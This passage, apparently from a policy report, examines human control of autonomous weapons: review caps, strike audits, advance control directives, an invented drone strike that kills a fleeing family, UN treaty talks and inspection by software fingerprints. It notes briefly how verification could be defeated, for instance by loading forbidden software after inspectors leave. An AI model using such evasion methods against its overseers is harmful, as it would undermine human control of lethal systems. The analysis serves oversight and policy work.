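A good display does not help an officer who has 20 seconds to read it, so an armed force could cap the number of targets each person reviews. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, an officer can complete about 20 in an eight-hour shift with breaks. A force that wants to approve 1,000 targets a day then needs 50 shifts, or 100 if two people must check each target. With only 20 shifts and one reviewer per target, it can approve at most about 400.

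Under the cap, commanders must decide which 400 targets matter most. The cap also slows the growth in strikes, a growth that worries Shereshevsky because of the total harm from large numbers of lawful attacks. The case for a cap depends on this arithmetic and the reports from Gaza, because none of the experiments described earlier varied the number of targets per reviewer.

Some of the 600 other targets will move before anyone reviews them, and a few may kill soldiers in the meantime. A cap therefore needs an exception for immediate threats. Commanders short of reviewers will be tempted to call every target an immediate threat, so someone outside the unit should count the exceptions. A cap also doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time it gives them, since an officer can approve 20 targets in ten minutes and spend the rest of the shift on other work.

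Caps are no use in air defence, because ten missiles may arrive together and a supervisor cannot leave some of them for later. People therefore have to make the important decisions beforehand, such as when to allow automatic mode and which parts of the sky to exclude.

### Review after strikes

Without a later review, mistakes can be fed back into the software as successes. Simpson and Müller's account of responsibility gives another reason for reviews. They compare weapons with a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a few patients. Judging whether the drug is safe enough requires a count across many patients, because one patient's hallucination doesn't show this. Similarly, one civilian death seldom shows whether a weapon meets its required reliability.

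Strikes are hard to review because a drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records, and a jammed one cannot send pictures. Even the piloted drones that Ukraine sent over the Bakhmut test area could not show what the dead soldiers had been doing. Using piloted drones for review also takes flights away from the search for new targets.

A force that cannot examine every strike should review a random sample. Units that choose which of their strikes are reviewed will tend to pick the clear successes. A force that waits for complaints will miss places where nobody survived to complain. The reviewers should not come from the unit that carried out the strike, and they have to establish who the dead were without relying on the target list.

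### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes combining many of these decisions in a written order, which she calls an advance control directive. It is modeled on the medical directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander, with lawyers and technical experts, would work through possible situations in simulation and then set out what the weapon may do when nobody can communicate with it.

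Devitt lists nine kinds of content for the directive, including the weapon's capabilities and weak points, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions the directive authorises, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records the weapon must keep. The directive also separates functions the manufacturer is responsible for from behaviour the commander authorised. That would help with the responsibility gap, because people would accept their share of responsibility before anyone died. Devitt adds that commanders cannot be truly responsible if others gave them only part of the relevant information.

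The medical precedent is discouraging, as Devitt acknowledges. Much evidence shows that such directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change quickly and patients cannot foresee them in enough detail. War is hardly more predictable. Devitt answers that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind. This helps when the plan is good, but if the two sides agree to a ceasefire while the weapon is in flight, a weapon that keeps to its plan would still attack.

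Careful planning may take days, and a column of tanks will have moved by then. Units would probably prepare standard directives and fill in the details for each mission. This is sensible, but the directive could become a form that somebody signs without reading. A long document may then do more to protect its writers from blame than to protect the people under the drone.

### One mission from order to review

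Suppose a brigade learns that enemy armour will cross a river at night, 25 km behind the front. Jamming there stops most piloted drones. The brigade has 12 autonomous drones that recognise armoured vehicles. A village lies 4 km from the crossing.

Two officers study the map and photographs before they look at the software's proposal. They choose 3 km of forest road between 1:00 and 1:40, when intercepted messages place the column there. The software proposes 15 km of road, including the village, from dusk until dawn. The commander chooses the smaller area. The display shows that the latest photograph of this area is nine days old, so the staff obtain a new one. The new photograph shows a sawmill with two tracked loaders, so they remove that stretch of road from the area.

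The developers updated the recognition software three days ago. The new version finds more vehicles but has passed only 60 tests, so its failure rate could be as high as about 5%. The old version has passed 600 tests, so its failure rate could be as high as about 0.5%, and the commander uses it for that reason.

The directive permits attacks only on tanks and armoured carriers. Four drones will go first, and the other eight will wait until someone has seen the results. A drone that loses its link may still search the approved stretch, because the commander has already considered what it might find there. It may not search anywhere else, and at 1:40 it must fly to a marsh and disarm.

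At 1:15 shells land near the village, and a family flees along the forest road on a tractor. Three drones hit armoured vehicles. The fourth matches the tractor to its target profile and kills the family, and nobody can stop it because the drones have lost their links. At 1:30 a reconnaissance aircraft photographs the road. The commander cancels the second launch, and several tanks cross the river.

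The safeguards kept the drones away from the village and the sawmill and prevented eight more attacks after the first mistake, but they did not save the family. A working link with a picture might have saved them, as might a decision not to attack. The staff could also have foreseen that shelling would drive villagers onto the road. The commander approved the road and the time, so he or she has to answer for the staff's failure to foresee this.

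A team from outside the brigade counts the dead and reports that the profile can match a tractor. The developers add tractors to their tests, and the staff add a question about escape routes to the standard directive. The next night more armour approaches the river. The commander has just watched tanks get across and wants to launch all 12 drones at once. The quickest way is to reuse the old directive, changing the date and the number of drones and leaving the new question blank.

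## What states have agreed and refused to agree

A commander who reuses an old directive and leaves the question about escape routes blank breaks the brigade's procedure and may also break the law of war. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Even the governments most opposed to a new treaty accept that the general law of war covers these weapons, so the dispute is over whether that law is enough.

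### Duties that bind now

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, states these duties most fully. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and, in case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian. They may not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target and cancelling the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined the protocol, but the United States and Israel accept the basic duties as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

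The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to a weapon that nobody can watch. In the invented mission, no one saw the family on the tractor, so it never became apparent that the attack had to stop. Read literally, the rule is easiest for an army to satisfy when it sees nothing. A more sensible reading would apply the duty at launch, requiring commanders who know they will be unable to cancel an attack to choose a time and place where they are unlikely to need to. States have not agreed on that reading.

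Article 36 of the protocol, from which the campaign group took its name, also requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts this legal review itself and need not publish the result. The review works better for a rifle than for trained software, which may change after it has been reviewed.

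### Directive 3000.09 and its exceptions

American officials must also follow a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. A similar panel must approve the weapon again before the armed forces field it.

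The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review, along with supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or mass attacks. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects, and non-lethal measures against objects, such as jamming. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for other weapons.

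Much of what has gone wrong so far involved weapons that these exceptions cover. The exception for supervised defences covers the Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A manufacturer can also avoid the review by keeping a weapon just within the definition of "semi-autonomous".

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, but no new text had been published by late September, 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. None seems to have appeared since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The revision may well loosen it. Hiebert quotes a January 2026 memo in which the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI, and a review by three senior officials is an obvious candidate for elimination.

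### The UN draft on human control

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and deals with particular kinds of weapon in separate protocols. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The members banned blinding lasers in a 1995 protocol, which 111 states had joined by May 2026.

From 2024, an expert group under a Dutch chair worked on a shared draft. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under its proposed measures, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and restrict the weapons to military objects. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for instance by learning in the field. States should be able to deactivate it in time, or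 build it to disarm or destroy itself.

The draft's only sentence on automation bias tells states to prevent and mitigate it "as much as possible". It mentions no specific measures, such as planted errors or a cap on targets per reviewer. It also applies only to autonomous weapons, although the evidence that people defer to machines comes largely from advisory software like Lavender.

The group also had to settle which weapons count as autonomous. According to a UN transcript of its last day, 4 September 2026, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. It excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target or, as in the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, a particular group of targets they have identified themselves. If people enter only a category of target and the machine picks which objects to attack,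 the weapon is autonomous. By this reading, the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would probably count, although its operators had chosen the petrol station.

### What disappeared in September 2026

On that last day, according to 谭's summary of a Washington Post investigation, the United States and Russia had the group delete requirements that weapons operate predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. The meeting was closed, with the cameras off and campaigners out of the room. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

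The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, and other evidence supports its account. Three days earlier, a speech published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had listed predictability, reliability and ethics among the provisions worth keeping. The week after the group adopted its report by consensus, Austria complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and last-minute changes from a few delegations, according to the machine transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, France listed other subjects missing from the result.

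| Subject | Earlier drafts | Text adopted on 4 September |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Predictable, reliable operation | Included | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Included | Left for later talks |
| Weapon changing its own mission | Only with a person's involvement if significant | Left for later talks |
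| Stopping the weapon | Timely shutdown or self-neutralisation | Where feasible |
| Measures against automation bias | Included | Kept |

The first row gives the new word order as the American and Turkish delegations described it. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to put "human" before both nouns, but in March the United States had refused the phrase "human control." Without "human," "control" could include limits that software enforces.

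The gap on modified weapons may do more harm, because retraining can effectively turn a reviewed weapon into a new one. The December draft would have had states review changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. The United States said afterwards that the group had simply needed more time on this subject.

The surviving text still has value because all the states taking part, including Russia and the United States, accepted that commanders should limit targets, area and duration, and that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. But the text creates no legal obligations, as Turkey stated for the record.

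### Why they disagree

The Red Cross and the campaigners want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, with rules for all the rest. The September text contains neither ban. In support of the ban on targeting people, the Red Cross raises concern for soldiers who surrender. Stop Killer Robots adds that developers can reduce bias in software but cannot eliminate it, so people who already face discrimination would be at particular risk. The bias argument is sound but incomplete, because soldiers are biased too, and nobody has measured whether soldiers or autonomous weapons would wrongly kill more people.

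The United States holds that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, and that a fixed standard would put its forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it. In a working paper of 4 November it added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that states can update a non-binding document as technology changes, without waiting for ratification. The argument about updating holds for any technical rule but is less persuasive for a principle such as "do not target people", which would not need updating.

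Several of the provisions that American diplomats wanted deleted resemble ones in the Pentagon's own directive. The two positions may be consistent, because a government can waive or rewrite its own policy but would lose that freedom if other states later turned the UN text into law. The main objection, from the Lieber Institute, is that officers in Gaza who faced thousands of targets had a flexible duty of judgment, which according to the reports became a formality. A fixed minimum might also have become one, but outsiders could have pointed to the breach.

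Russia told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should decide what form that control takes. It sees no convincing case for new prohibitions and claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. If every state defines control for itself, Russia could say that whoever programmed the route to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was in control.

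China's position is less clear. It supports further rules by consensus, has at times backed some kind of ban, and abstained when the UN voted in October. According to Georgetown University research that Hiebert describes, thousands of procurement requests show that China's army is developing AI to identify and strike targets. The researchers suggest one motive is that China's leaders distrust their own officers. If so, the leaders may want a machine that carries out orders without an officer's judgment.

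European governments agree that people must keep control of autonomous weapons but disagree on how strict that control must be, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). Germany derives the requirement from the law of war and wants it in a treaty. France would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a chain of command. It accepts "partially autonomous" ones if people exercise enough control over their whole life cycle, which leaves room for its own arms industry. Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any, but it prefers "context-appropriate" human involvement, partly because its forces work closely with American ones. The European Union can enforce human control in practice through its defence fund, which pays only for projects that keep meaningful human control over lethal decisions.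 But many European systems depend on American components and software, which limits how far European governments can enforce their own standard.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the September text. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compares the very different proposals before them with the final document.

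| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

A binding treaty had wide support. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. According to Automated Decision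 Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states had said a year earlier that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. That was a narrower commitment, so support has grown by less than the rise from 42 to 98 suggests.

But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the members never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording shrank over the final night. On Friday afternoon, the draft on the screen included a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define. By about two in the morning, it contained a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation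 was said to lack instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the wording had been reduced to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold, who favours a treaty, is describing a closed meeting, and the final document does not record who objected or why. But the account is believable, because Russia has publicly spoken against new prohibitions.

The final document gives the expert group until 2028 to write an instrument setting out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should carry it out. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend whether members should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, and the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate does go further than the previous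 one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But the group needed 30 days of formal meetings to agree on those elements, and it now has 20 days for the whole text.

The missing word probably matters less than the fight over it suggests, because Russia or the United States could have blocked the finished protocol even under a mandate to negotiate. But such a mandate would have settled that the members were writing a treaty, and they will now have to argue about that again in 2028.

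Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, where no single state has a veto. Løvold thinks they will have to. South Africa, which wanted negotiations, warned in September that moving the talks elsewhere would create rival forums and deepen the divisions. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. Such a treaty would not have kept the drone out of Zaporizhzhia, but it could still change what its members buy and whom they sell to.

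### The summit declaration of February 2026

Governments have also tried non-binding declarations. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in 2023, and China endorsed its declaration. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not.

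The declaration was meant to put the earlier principles into practice. It drew on an expert commission's report, which recommended that humans be responsible from design to use and that AI never be allowed to authorise a nuclear strike.

This result weakens the American case for a non-binding instrument at the UN. Non-binding texts are supposed to attract states that would never sign a treaty, but here those states refused one. They may have disliked the content or the forum more than the idea. Hiebert suggests that the 35 should develop a code of conduct anyway and keep it ready for when the major powers see its value.

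### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If governments won't set limits, the companies that supply their weapons and software might. Anthropic tried in early 2026, when it was the only company whose AI models the Pentagon allowed on its classified networks. It refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could ensure that such weapons would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The Pentagon wanted permission for "any lawful use".

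On 27 February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove the company's models and struck a deal with OpenAI the same day. Hours later, according to press reports that Hiebert cites, American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in the attack on Iran. Legal experts expected the government's case against Anthropic to fail in court, but the Pentagon already had another supplier.

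This dispute is fairly discouraging evidence about whether a supplier can set limits. Anthropic could withhold its consent and make the dispute public, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying elsewhere, and it was punished for trying to set limits. Its limits would also have left much of the problem unaddressed, because Claude's reported work in Iran was in planning and intelligence, where a person formally decides. A drone that recognises lorries also needs only a small program on a cheap computer, which many firms can supply.

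OpenAI's agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. A change in policy could therefore remove the protection, unless the contract fixes the wording as of a particular date. The company also points out that it provides its models only through the cloud, so nobody can install them on a weapon. This is a better safeguard than a promise, because a drone whose link is jammed cannot use the model. But a model in a data centre could still propose targets to an officer, or send instructions to a drone that is still connected.

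### What an inspector could see

The December 2025 draft does not provide for inspections. States would review their own weapons, investigate their own incidents and exchange information voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey declared in September that nothing in the text requires anyone to share source code or training data. Sharing them would carry a real security risk, because an enemy who obtained a weapon's recognition software could study it to find ways to deceive it.

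If states nevertheless agreed to let inspectors into a drone depot, the inspectors could measure each drone's range and warhead and see whether it has a camera, a processor and an antenna. A drone with a powerful processor and no antenna would be suspicious, as the wrecks in Zaporizhzhia were. But inspectors could not tell from an antenna whether anyone would use it, and what the drone does when it loses its link depends on its software.

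Inspectors could check software without reading it. A standard calculation turns any program into a short string of characters, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The owner could register the fingerprint of an approved version, and inspectors could compare it with the fingerprint of the software on each drone they check. If 100 of 10,000 drones carried a forbidden version, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors would detect the forbidden version only if the drone reported its software accurately, and the owner could load that version after they left. A matching fingerprint would also show only that the program is the registered one, not whether it can distinguish a tractor from a tank.

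Compliance with a ban on targeting people would be especially hard to verify. The same camera and processor can recognise vehicles or soldiers, and the difference may be one line in a list of categories. Ukrainian experts could read such a list in a Russian drone because it was unencrypted.

The most useful evidence after an attack would be a record of who chose the target, when they chose it, and what they could see. Operators' stations could keep such records even when the drone destroys itself, and states could make the records hard to alter secretly. But if a drone chose its target after losing its link, the station would have only the orders given before launch. A state can also refuse to hand over the records, and the Pentagon has not released even its own findings on Minab.

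Target lists would be easier to inspect in one respect, because an inspector can read a log of approvals without access to source code. If one officer approved 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, the inspector can rule out a careful review, because each target got an average of 29 seconds. An officer who approved 20 could have spent 24 minutes on each, but the inspector would not know whether the officer had opened the files.
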